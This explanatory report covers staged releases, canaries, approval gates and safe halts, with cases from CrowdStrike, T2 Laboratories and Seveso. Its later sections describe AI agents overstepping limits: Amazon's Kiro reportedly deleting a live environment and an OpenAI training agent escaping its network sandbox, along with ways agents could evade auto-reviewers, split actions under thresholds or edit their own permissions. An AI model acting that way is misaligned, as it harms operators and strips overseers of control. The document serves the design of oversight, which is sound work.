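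Some faults can't appear in a small run, however long it lasts. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* gives the example of Keyhole, the service that supplies satellite images to Google Maps and Google Earth. On Christmas Eve 2011, a website that tracked Santa's journey sent Keyhole 25 times its normal peak traffic. Months of trouble-free use by a few people would not have shown whether Keyhole could handle that much traffic.

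### Canary releases

Google's *Canarying Releases* describes a canary release, in which a release tool installs the new version on a small part of the service (the canary) and leaves the rest (the control) on the old one. Monitoring software then compares the two. If the canary has many more errors, the tool pauses the rollout and restores the old version, or calls a person. Otherwise it gives the new version a larger share of the traffic and checks again.

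Suppose a new version fails 20% of requests, the service receives 1,000 requests a second, and monitoring takes ten minutes to detect the problem. A full release would cause 120,000 failures in that time. A canary with 5% of the traffic would cause 6,000. The overall failure rate would then be 1%, which could be mistaken for normal variation, so the team needs separate figures for the canary and the control.

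A canary also has to run at the right time. Performance faults usually appear only under heavy load, so a canary run at three in the morning may miss them. Comparing the whole service before and after a release is also risky, because users may behave differently on Monday than on Sunday. Google recommends choosing a few measures that reflect problems users would notice, perhaps no more than a dozen. If the limits on these measures are too strict, false holds become so common that operators may ignore the canary or switch it off.

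*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how Google automated the comparison. The system evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day and gives each a pass or a fail, using at least five minutes of data. Its developers estimate that it has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough to need a formal investigation. Groups at Google that don't use it have noticeably more of these investigations, though they may differ in other ways. The developers considered deliberately ignoring some failed canaries as an experiment, but expected the results to be too noisy to be useful.

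Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports an estimate from the navigation company Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. This, too, is a company's own estimate, but the method doesn't have to be very effective to be worthwhile. If 1.6% of changes cause an incident, as in the FCA's sample of financial firms, preventing a quarter of these incidents would avoid one per 250 releases. The total wait per incident avoided would be about 21 hours with five-minute canaries and 250 hours with one-hour canaries.

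### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs deep inside Windows on its customers' computers. The company updates Falcon by releasing new versions and by sending out small data files that describe suspicious behaviour for it to look for.

Before July 2024, CrowdStrike released its program in stages, but not its data files. According to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the program went first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to customers' Windows machines all at once, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices (*Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). That was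 less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

#### What the checks missed

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new detection feature whose definition listed 21 input fields, while the program supplied only 20 values. The July file was the first to require a specific value in the 21st field. When the program looked for that value, it read past the end of the list and Windows crashed.

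Before the release, CrowdStrike had tested the feature by hand, with automated tests that included a fixed set of 12 cases, and with a stress test. All the automated cases used a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the 21st field, so the program never had to read the missing 21st value. The Content Validator, a separate tool, then checked the July file, but it passed the file because it assumed that the program would supply 21 values.

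CrowdStrike also had evidence from real use. It had sent out four earlier files for the same feature without trouble, and it lists those successes among its reasons for releasing the July file. But none of the four had needed the 21st value, so they provided no evidence about the fault, and more files like them wouldn't have either.

A canary would very probably have caught this fault, because affected machines crashed soon after receiving the file. If the rollout had started with 1% of the affected machines and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

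Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but it did not repair the others. Many crashed again each time they restarted, and an automatic rollback works only if the machine can still receive it, so technicians had to fix them by hand. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

#### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike now puts new data files through a canary test, then releases them to successively larger groups of machines, called deployment rings. After each step, it allows "bake-in time" to collect data before the next, and it can roll back the file if problems appear. Customers can choose when and where to install these files. CrowdStrike also corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the input list.

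Security companies have good reason to send some files quickly, since customers remain exposed to a new attack while they wait. But the July file was meant to collect information about possible new attack techniques, so waiting an extra hour would probably have done little harm. For a file that blocks an attack already under way, the company could shorten the waits without skipping the first ring.

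Microsoft now requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, in monitored rings, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025).

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a similar gap in late 2025. It released software gradually, but many configuration changes reached its whole network almost immediately. InfoQ (2026) reports that one such change disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November, and another affected roughly 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes on 5 December.

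Cloudflare has since extended gradual release and automatic rollback to most configuration changes. In one system, customers on the free plan receive changes first, so a fault should affect only a small share of them before the system reverses it. The safety programme also caused an outage in February 2026, when Cloudflare tried to replace a risky manual step with an automated one and the new configuration broke a service that some customers used to manage their internet addresses.

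These failures suggest that an operator should roll out in stages anything that can change how a system behaves, even if it isn't program code. For a coding agent, this includes its instructions and its underlying model.

### Approving production in factories

A manufacturer can't roll back brake parts that are already in cars. The main industrial procedures therefore call for evidence from the real production line before customers receive the product.

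In aerospace, first article inspection checks a part from the first production run against every requirement on its drawing. The inspector also confirms the material and any special processes, such as heat treatment. The inspection typically takes from a few hours for a simple part to several days for a complex one. A bracket with 150 features at three minutes each would take 7.5 hours and cost $600 at $80 an hour. The manufacturer repeats all or part of the inspection after a significant change to the design, tooling or production site, or after a two-year gap in production.

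The inspection shows that the line can make the part correctly, but one good part is weak evidence about the next thousand. A process that spoils one part in ten would still pass a one-part inspection 90% of the time.

Under the production part approval process (PPAP) used by carmakers, a supplier normally runs the actual production line for one to eight hours and makes at least 300 consecutive parts, unless the customer agrees otherwise. The supplier then sends the customer measurements, test results and an analysis of possible failures, usually with sample parts. The customer can approve the part, reject it, or allow limited shipments for a time. The paperwork and the customer's decision often take weeks.

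Simply counting defects in 300 parts would reveal a one-in-100 fault 95% of the time, but a one-in-1,000 fault only 26% of the time. Measurements can reveal more, because they show how close the good parts came to failing. Engineers use a capability index:

index = distance from the average to the nearest limit / (3 × standard deviation)

The usual target is 1.67, which puts the nearest limit five standard deviations from the average. If the measurements follow a bell curve, only about one part in 3.5 million will fall outside that limit. Counting defects in 300 parts could not establish a rate that low. But the estimate no longer holds if the process drifts, for example because a cutting tool wears down, so the factory has to keep measuring after approval.

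#### Validating a drug-making process

Drug manufacturers also have to show that they can repeat a process. FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) divides the work into three stages. In the first, the manufacturer designs the process using laboratory and pilot studies. In the second, it checks the building and equipment, then makes commercial-scale batches with its usual staff and procedures. It takes more samples from these batches than it would in routine production. In the third, it monitors the process for signs of change for as long as it makes the product.

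The pause comes at the end of the second stage, which the manufacturer must complete before it sells the drug. The manufacturer's quality unit approves the tests and acceptance criteria before the batches begin, which makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result. Results from small batches can support the decision, but FDA also wants data from commercial-scale batches.

FDA does not set a number of batches, though three is customary. If each took two weeks to make and test, three in a row would take six weeks. If everything else were ready, a company would lose $4.2 million in that time on a drug that would earn $100,000 a day. It can avoid much of this delay by doing the work while FDA reviews its application, and it can sell the batches if they are acceptable.

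The three procedures differ in who can release the pause:

| Procedure | Main evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| First article inspection | Every feature of a part from the first production run | Manufacturer, often with the customer's review |
| Production part approval | Usually at least 300 consecutive parts | Customer |
| Drug process qualification | Commercial-scale batches, with extra sampling | Manufacturer's quality unit, subject to FDA inspection |

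A carmaker's approval is the most independent of the three, because the supplier can't release its own part.

### Why larger vessels are harder to cool

Making a chemical in larger batches can change the reaction conditions even if the recipe stays the same. Many reactions give off heat throughout the liquid, but a simple vessel loses heat mainly through its walls. Doubling every dimension of the vessel increases its volume eightfold but its surface area only fourfold, so each litre has half as much surface through which to lose heat.

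If a vessel becomes s times as wide and keeps its shape, its surface area per litre falls to 1/s of its original value. A mixture in a small flask may lose heat so easily that a chemist has to warm it, while the same mixture in a large reactor needs powerful cooling.

Temperature makes this more dangerous. As a mixture warms, the reaction usually speeds up and produces heat at a steeply rising rate, while heat loss through the walls rises only in proportion to the temperature difference across them. Above a certain temperature, cooling can't keep up and the result is a runaway reaction, which accelerates until it runs out of material or the vessel bursts.

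#### The T2 Laboratories explosion

T2 Laboratories was a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made a fuel additive. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) describes how one of its owners, a chemist, ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor in 2000 and 2001. He reported no extreme heating, and the reactor sometimes needed warming but never cooling.

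The company then built a plant with a 2,450-gallon reactor, which holds about 9,300 times as much as the laboratory vessel. If the two have the same shape, the larger is 21 times as wide and has about 440 times the surface area, so each litre has only a twenty-first of the cooling surface it had in the laboratory.

Three of the first ten full-scale batches heated up unexpectedly, starting with the first in January 2004, and one of the three became a runaway reaction. T2 changed the recipe from batch to batch instead of repeating one to isolate the cause. After batch 11, it told its investors that the plant had started up successfully. At batch 42, it increased the batch size by a third. The Board found no record of a new safety analysis for the larger batches, which could release more energy and probably needed different cooling and pressure relief.

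On 19 December 2007, during batch 175, the operator reported a cooling problem. Ten minutes later the reactor exploded. The blast killed four people, including one of the owners, and injured 32, most of whom worked at nearby businesses. The Board concluded that the cooling had probably failed. The cooling system had no backup, and the pressure relief was too weak for a runaway reaction.

The Board had the recipe tested and found that a second, much more violent reaction began once the mixture became hotter than intended. The owner's small batches had never reached that temperature, so they had shown that the recipe worked under normal conditions but not what would happen without cooling.

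The plant's own record was not much more reassuring. By batch 175, T2 had made 133 batches at the larger size without an explosion. Under the rule for clean records, this gives 95% confidence only that the chance of an explosion was below about 2.3% per batch. T2 was making three batches a week by then, so a rate just under that limit would mean more than three explosions a year.

A mandatory pause before the first full-scale batch could have required a hazard study, which one of T2's design consultants had said was necessary. The Board found no evidence that T2 did one. T2 could also have stopped after the early overheating and when it increased the batch size. The law did not require a pre-startup review because the process fell outside the federal process safety standard.

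At each of those points, a reviewer could have asked what would happen to a full batch if the cooling stopped. Engineers can investigate this by testing small samples in instruments that retain heat as a large vessel does. Running additional batches successfully under normal cooling would not have answered the question.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had already investigated four runaway reactions in which companies, like T2, had failed to recognise the hazard. *Chemical Manufacturing Incident* covers one of them, which injured nine workers at a Morton International plant in New Jersey in 1998. The Board also found in these investigations that companies relying on laboratory tests can underestimate how hot a full-scale batch will become. The investigations can't show how often small runs mislead, because the Board investigates accidents and not the many processes that scale up safely.

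### From a self-driving laboratory to a plant

Most self-driving laboratories work with small samples and do not control a production plant. They usually hand over a recipe and its supporting data to process chemists and engineers, who adapt the recipe to larger equipment, often through one or more intermediate sizes. The handover is a natural place for a mandatory pause because people already have to do work there.

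The laboratory's data may omit measurements that matter at the plant. Software that searches for the highest yield may not measure how fast a mixture releases heat unless its goal includes this. It may also choose conditions that are easy to control in a vial but not in a tank. Before release, the reviewer should therefore ask for measurements of heat and gas production, and for tests of what happens when cooling or stirring stops.

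Scaling up in stages gives the reviewer more chances to spot a problem. T2 could have split its jump from one litre to about 9,300 into four roughly tenfold steps. Each step would have roughly halved the cooling surface per litre, and engineers could have compared the measured heating with their prediction before going further. They would still have needed to test a cooling failure separately, because normal runs could have gone well at every size.

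Some producers can avoid large vessels by using many small reactors, or by pumping material continuously through a small one. A one-litre reactor that replaces its contents every ten minutes processes 144 litres a day and still has a large cooling surface for its volume. It would need about 64 days to match one fill of T2's reactor. Sixty-four such reactors could do it in about a day, but a mistake in their shared control software could affect them all at once. A plant could try new settings on one reactor first, as software teams do with canary releases.

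### Automatic holds and human decisions

An automatic hold works well when a fault quickly changes something the system measures and stopping the rollout limits the harm. A web page that crashes for 20% of visitors meets both conditions. A release tool can detect the crashes and restore the old page before anyone opens the alert.

Suppose a new version of a billing program rounds every invoice down by a few cents. It doesn't crash or slow down, so a canary that measures only errors and response times will pass it. Restoring the old program won't correct the invoices that customers have already received. A reviewer should compare a sample of invoices with the correct amounts before full release. Once she knows what to look for, she can add that comparison to the automatic checks.

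Human review after a canary may not be worth its cost for routine changes. Suppose 1% of releases have a serious fault that would cost $500,000, and the canary stops 80% of those releases. A reviewer who catches 20% of the rest prevents an average loss of $200 per release, less than the $600 that review and waiting cost in the earlier example. If each fault would cost $50 million, the reviewer would prevent an average loss of $20,000 per release. Ignoring repair costs and false holds, review breaks even when a fault would cost $1.5 million.

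A person should also decide whether to proceed when the next step takes the artifact outside the conditions of the small run. T2's larger batches did this, and so did CrowdStrike's first use of the 21st field. Nobody at CrowdStrike knew the field was untested, but an automated check could at least have flagged that the July file was the first to use it.

People with the authority to override an automatic hold can also weaken it. Davidovič and Beyer report that some Google teams disregarded a failed canary and released a broken version. Their system also learns what is normal for each service, so if a team keeps retrying a bad release, the system eventually stops flagging the problem. An operator could prevent this by requiring someone to explain the failure before a second attempt, and by keeping failed attempts out of the record of normal behaviour until someone has explained them.

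The same system is most lenient when it has no past results for a measure, as is common with a new service. A first release therefore needs limits that a person has set in advance. If the monitoring breaks and the system can't evaluate the release, the rollout should normally stop where it is, provided the old version still works and the new one isn't an urgent fix.

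## How a halt is enforced and when stopping is itself dangerous

A halt has two parts that can fail separately. The pipeline has to stop, and when it restarts it has to do what the reviewer approved, not something that changed after she read it.

### From request to restart

Suppose a planning agent proposes a new reaction for a laboratory robot to run. The pipeline first freezes the proposal by saving a read-only copy of the protocol, the materials list and the machine settings. If the agent could keep editing during the review, a chemist might approve 20 mL of a reagent and the robot might then add 200 mL.

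The pipeline stores its evidence with the frozen copy, including test results, warnings from automated checks and the version of the model that wrote the protocol. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) adds "no-pass" criteria, conditions that block a proposal at a gate. It describes a system for writing scientific papers in which AI reviewers can advise but not approve. In a test, two language models invented up to 25% of their citations without the system's evidence rules and none with them. This gives some support to written rules about evidence, but the test didn't measure what the human approvals added.

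When the chemist approves the protocol, the system checks who she is, whether she may release this type of reaction, and whether someone else submitted it. It then ties her approval to the exact version she read. It can do this by storing a hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents, in the approval. Changing a single digit in the protocol changes the hash, so the robot's controller can compare hashes and refuse a protocol that doesn't match. The approval should also state how many runs it covers.

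Approvals need an expiry time because laboratory conditions change, and the condition that changes fastest should set the limit. In the earlier laboratory example, the intermediate compound has a 12-hour half-life, so its concentration falls by 5% in about 53 minutes. An approval that assumes the concentration is within 5% of the measured value should therefore last less than an hour.

Just before the run, the controller checks again that the right reagents are in place, the doors are in the expected position, and nobody else is using the instrument. If something important has changed, the request goes back to the reviewer, even if her approval has not expired.

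### Failing closed

A gate fails closed if the pipeline stops whenever a check is missing, uncertain or broken, and fails open if the pipeline carries on. The chemistry committee failed open when its combining code turned a rejection into an approval.

Whether a halt holds when the approval system fails often depends on what the controller checks for. One controller might run a reaction protocol unless it finds a rejection, while another runs it only if it finds a valid approval. They behave identically until the approval server crashes and sends neither message. The first controller then runs the protocol, while the second waits.

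When a pipeline fails closed, every outage causes a false hold. If the approval server is down 0.5% of the time, a laboratory that runs around the clock loses up to 44 hours a year. A backup server can reduce that loss without letting unapproved work through.

The pipeline shouldn't be able to grant its own permission. An agent that can write to the approval record can release its own work, whether through a bug or because its training rewarded finishing the task. Approval should require an account that the agent can't use. Similarly, giving the agent a database account without permission to delete is a stronger safeguard than instructing it to ask before deleting anything, because the restriction holds even if the model doesn't follow the instruction.

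### An agent that works within approved limits

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, published in November 2026, tested this separation on a real instrument. People prepared 28 small samples, most of them to test ways of making an organic dye. An agent then decided which to measure, in what order, and how to interpret the results.

The agent could draft the campaign's limits, but a researcher had to approve the objective, samples, measurement method, injection volume and maximum number of injections, and also switch on the agent's permission to act. After that, the agent could submit measurements, repeat failed ones and end the campaign without further approval. It could not approve a campaign, exceed the limits, delete records or command the instrument directly. Software on the laboratory's server checked each request against the limits, and separate software on the instrument's computer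 checked the method and whether the instrument was free.

During the campaign, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the checks refused or deferred 12 requests. Six were repeated calls or requests for a sample already in the queue. Two would have created a campaign that already existed, and three came when the instrument was in use or its queue was full. Only one tested the human release, when the agent tried to submit a measurement before the researcher had switched on its permission. The software refused, and the agent posted a request in the project's chat room. All 12 requests came in the first 52 minutes. Later, the agent worked for nearly eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher.

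These results show that the software enforced its rules in ordinary use. They don't show how often it would catch dangerous requests, because nobody planted any to test it. The checks also cover only whether a measurement is authorised, not whether the chemistry is hazardous.

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went straight into the campaign record without formal approval. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the change did no harm, but the limit in force no longer matched the one on the approval card. If people are likely to change their minds after approving a campaign, the system needs an amendment step that is as easy to use as the original approval.

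Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign either, so it remains untested on a live run.

The limit also affected how quickly the agent found the best sample. The researchers replayed the saved measurements to the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, with different limits. When it could measure only some of the 28 samples, it typically found the best one around its seventh measurement. In the one replay where it could measure all 28, it worked through them in order and didn't reach the best until the 21st. A person who approves a generous limit to avoid a second review may therefore get a slower search.

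### The Kiro incident at Amazon

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, had contributed to a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro change a live system, and it reportedly decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

Changes like this normally needed a second person's approval. According to the newspaper, AWS treated the tool as an extension of the engineer using it and gave it the same permissions, and this engineer could make the change without that approval. Amazon said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

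Amazon called the incident user error, not AI error. It blamed a misconfigured access role and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It also said the interruption was limited to one region and to Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and that it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

Amazon is right that the permissions made the deletion possible, but the tool may also have made a bad decision. An engineer with the same permissions might have hesitated before deleting a whole environment, and the public accounts don't show whether anyone saw that step before it ran. The dispute matters less for the design of a gate, because both explanations lead to the same remedy. An agent should have narrower permissions than the person who starts it, and the system should refuse a large deletion until a second person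 approves it. Amazon did add mandatory peer review for access to live systems, before the disputed sign-off rule that followed its retail outages in March.

### OpenAI's pause and its 35-second halt

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got past the network restrictions on its isolated environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. In *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, Stan (2026) reports that a monitoring alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and employees had to shut it down manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

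OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It also decided not to resume training the model involved.

OpenAI has since described Control Room, a central halt system for its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a model's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how the system works. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to be stopped. The next time that job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions briefly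 instead of checking each one afresh. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers, which include all research on frontier models.

The halt doesn't depend on each researcher having written a working stop function, which is a clear improvement. But the 35 seconds start when someone or something decides to stop the job, so if staff took two hours to decide, the model would run for two hours and 35 seconds. OpenAI now wants detected internet access to stop a job automatically, which would remove that wait if the automatic stop works. The September run is a reason to test it regularly.

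#### Reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company handles a model from training to release. The model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that each review covers both the model and its safeguards, and that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

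The model runs in isolation during research, but when staff use it, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. Before staff use the model, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get past safety limits and how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour. OpenAI also replays past coding sessions to see how the model would act in ordinary work. Before public release, it runs more safety tests, including automated attacks, and examines alerts from staff use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

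Staff use resembles a canary release, because fewer people use the model and OpenAI can watch them closely. But it limits exposure less than the number of users suggests, because a model that can change the company's source code can affect everyone who later uses that code. OpenAI calls the move out of isolation a large change in risk. Its safety advisory group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process, but outside testing comes only before public release. The check before staff use is therefore weaker than the one before public release by the nuclear industry's standard, which requires that inspectors not have done the work they inspect.

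OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for an even earlier gate, at which a developer should need a safety case (structured safety documentation) before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The paper acknowledges that these safety cases can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

### When stopping is dangerous

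Control Room stops a model from producing more output, but it would not turn off a heater that the model had already switched on. In a physical process, stopping everything at once can itself cause an accident.

The release of dioxin, a highly toxic compound, at Seveso in Italy began with a halt. On 10 July 1976, workers at the ICMESA chemical plant interrupted a batch before distillation had finished because the plant was closing for the weekend. They turned off the heating and, about 15 minutes later, the stirrer. The usual explanation is that the reactor's upper wall was much hotter than the liquid and, without stirring, heated only the top layer. A slow reaction started there and sped up over the next seven hours until a safety disc burst, releasing a cloud that contained dioxin. Almost 200 people, mostly children, developed a severe skin disease, and the authorities evacuated more than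 700 from the worst-affected area.

The plant needed a defined safe state, a condition in which the batch could sit unattended for a weekend. Turning off the equipment did not create one. Continued stirring and active cooling could have brought the whole batch down to a safe temperature before shutdown.

Engineers can estimate in advance when a reaction may stop. For a batch with all its ingredients already in the vessel, the highest temperature it could reach from the intended reaction if cooling failed is:

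current temperature + share still unreacted × temperature rise of the full reaction without cooling

Suppose a chemical batch runs at 60 °C, the full reaction would heat it by 150 °C without cooling, and the mixture starts to decompose at 120 °C. If cooling failed at the start, the batch could reach 210 °C. Once 60% has reacted, the remaining 40% can add only 60 °C, which would bring the batch to 120 °C. The pipeline could therefore pause safely before mixing the ingredients or well after the 60% point, but in between it must keep cooling the vessel. Adding one ingredient slowly allows pauses at more points, provided it reacts about as fast as it arrives, because little unreacted material builds up.

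A mandatory pause in a plant should block the next step but leave protective equipment running. For example, if the power or air supply fails, a spring usually closes the valve that feeds in a reactive ingredient but opens the one that supplies cooling water. A system that fails closed, meaning that it withholds permission to proceed, can therefore need some valves to fail open.

The agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* has a simpler version of this problem. Its emergency stop refuses new requests but lets a measurement already under way finish. The designer of such a stop also has to decide what happens to measurements waiting in the instrument's queue. The queue can hold 20 measurements of 15 minutes each, so a full queue would keep the instrument busy for five hours.

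Software can have unsafe stopping points too. A program halted halfway through moving money between accounts may have taken it from one without adding it to the other. Databases handle this with transactions, which either complete every step or undo them all.

### Does Article 14 require a pause?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't require most of them to pause for approval. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for problems, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

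The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exemptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

In other cases, a pause may still be the only practical way to comply. Oversight must be effective and proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy, and a person can't interrupt an irreversible step that takes two seconds. A regulator could reasonably conclude that such a step needs approval beforehand, though the text doesn't say so.

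Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and the safety of critical infrastructure. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that EU negotiators agreed on in May 2026, moves that date to 2 December 2027. For AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices, it moves the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Many of the pipelines described here may fall outside Article 14 even then. The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which could include the agent in a self-driving laboratory. An ordinary coding agent isn't on the high-risk list. A company that wants these pipelines to stop for approval will usually have to impose the pause itself.

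## Pausing at fixed stages or only when risk is high

A company that sets up its own pause can stop every artifact at a chosen stage (a fixed policy) or stop only those that a rule or model marks as risky (a triggered policy).

Fixed pauses are easy to audit. If a robot ran 1,000 protocols last month, there should be 1,000 approvals on file, and an inspector can count them without knowing any chemistry. With a triggered policy, she would also have to judge whether any of the unreviewed protocols should have been reviewed. A fixed pause also covers dangers that nobody foresaw. CrowdStrike had no reason to think its July 2024 file was unusual, so a trigger based on known risks would probably have let it through. The company now releases every file in stages, including those that look safe.

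The argument for triggers is that reviewers have limited attention. A chemist who reviews all 1,000 protocols a month has to check about 50 each working day, and people who see long runs of harmless items miss more of the dangerous ones. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals". If a trigger picks out the three protocols a day that are irreversible, unfamiliar, widely exposed or uncertain, she has time to look up the reagents and question the plan.

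### How an artifact gets its risk tier

The simplest rule is to pause before any action that changes something. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes a laboratory system in which an AI agent can check a device's status freely but needs a user's approval for every operation that changes something. *From Overload to Insights* (2026) studied an agent that helps scientists analyse data, and similarly limited approval requests to editing and running code, to save people's attention for critical decisions.

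This rule is easy to apply, but it puts renaming a file in the same tier as deleting a database. It also treats all reading as safe, although an agent that reads a password file can do serious harm later. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on agents' permissions, describes a finer method in which an action's risk score rises if it touches secrets or personal data, makes a lasting change, or affects many users.

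AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts agents' actions by impact and reversibility into autonomous, notify and approve tiers. The notify tier works like a witness point only if the notice arrives early enough for someone to object.

Some systems assign tiers to tools instead. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) describes software with three privilege levels (safe, unsafe and dangerous) that determine which tools an agent can use. When the agent works in a real laboratory, a person must also approve each command that changes an instrument. This approval is useful because the same tool can be harmless at one setting and dangerous at another. For example, heating a solvent to 40 °C may be routine, but 140 °C could burst the vessel.

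An operator who scores several kinds of risk should assign the tier by the worst score, not the average. For example, a single flask of an engineered virus has low exposure today, but nobody could recall the virus if it escaped. Averaging the scores would let the low exposure offset that irreversibility.

### AWS's advice on approving changes

AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* covers changes to the agents themselves. It warns against using one light approval process for all changes, because rewording a prompt would then get the same scrutiny as giving an agent more autonomy. It also warns against requiring human sign-off for every change, which slows work and encourages people to bypass the process.

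AWS recommends three tiers of checks for changes. Minor wording and logging changes need only automated checks. New tool integrations and changes to a model's parameters also need review by a colleague. Replacing the model, changing its safeguards or increasing its autonomy needs automated checks and approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner. The automated checks run first, so nobody reviews a change that fails them.

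The highest tier is particularly relevant to automated pipelines because a new model can change every artifact the pipeline produces afterward. An operator who reviews each molecule but doesn't require approval to replace the model that designs them is giving the largest change the least scrutiny.

AWS's advice on absent reviewers is riskier. AWS suggests that teams could approve low-risk changes automatically after a timeout and send higher-risk ones to a backup reviewer. But changes in the lowest tier don't wait for a person anyway, so automatic approval would seem to matter only for changes that someone thought a person should see. Sending those to a backup reviewer too would keep the pause mandatory.

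### Stopping anything outside the protocol

Le Cong, a Stanford professor who co-founded the laboratory AI project LabOS, suggested a different trigger in an interview with the biotechnology news outlet GEN. He recommends adding this sentence to the AI's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval."

Suppose a robot is following a protocol to stir a mixture at 0 °C, but the mixture becomes too thick and the agent wants to warm it to 30 °C. Under Cong's rule, the agent has to ask even if it sees no danger in warming the mixture. It only has to notice that the protocol doesn't include this step, which is much easier than predicting an accident.

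As Cong words it, though, the rule is an instruction that the agent might not follow. It would be a mandatory pause only if the robot's controller compared each command with the approved protocol and refused any that didn't match. The rule also doesn't stop a dangerous step that is already in the protocol, so someone has to review the protocol first.

*Agentic Laboratories of the Future* (2026), a paper by Cong and colleagues, sets a broader condition. Software would handle predictable work such as formatting data and tracking instruments, while people would have to approve "ambiguous, surprising, or high-consequence steps". This rule could catch a dangerous step in an approved protocol, but only if something recognises the step as dangerous. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't reliably ask for help when it doesn't realise its work has gone wrong. A laboratory could use both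 rules, with a written list of high-consequence steps so that the agent doesn't have to decide which steps qualify.

### How a misclassified artifact escapes

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox that restricts its network access and the files it can change. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an option in which a separate AI reviewer examines requests to go beyond those limits. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and got no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have prompted users 720 times.

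The reviewer also denied the action in 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, but that figure covers only actions sent to the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions, or write a request that seems harmless.

Users can also create gaps by accident. A sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had a standing rule that allowed every command beginning with "python". Because the rule goes by a command's name instead of its effect, it lets an agent run almost any Python program.

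Splitting an action into smaller pieces can defeat a threshold. If refunds above $1,000 need approval, an agent can pay out $5,000 in ten refunds of $500 without triggering a review. The threshold should therefore apply to the total over a day or a campaign as well as to each action.

An agent that can edit its own permissions can avoid review. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing workflows in which agents can edit files in a user's project folders without asking. Changes elsewhere in the user's home directory always need approval, because they could alter the agent's own permission settings. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a proposal for running agents across a business, no AI agent can change its recorded level of trust for a task. Only a person can raise that level, though a simple program may lower it after a serious decline in performance.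 The same principle should apply to people, so a manager waiting for an artifact shouldn't be able to move it into a tier with less review.

### Comparing the policies on 1,000 artifacts

Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 artifacts a month, 20 of them dangerous, and each review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing everything takes 250 hours a month. If overloaded reviewers catch 14% of the dangerous artifacts, about 17 get through.

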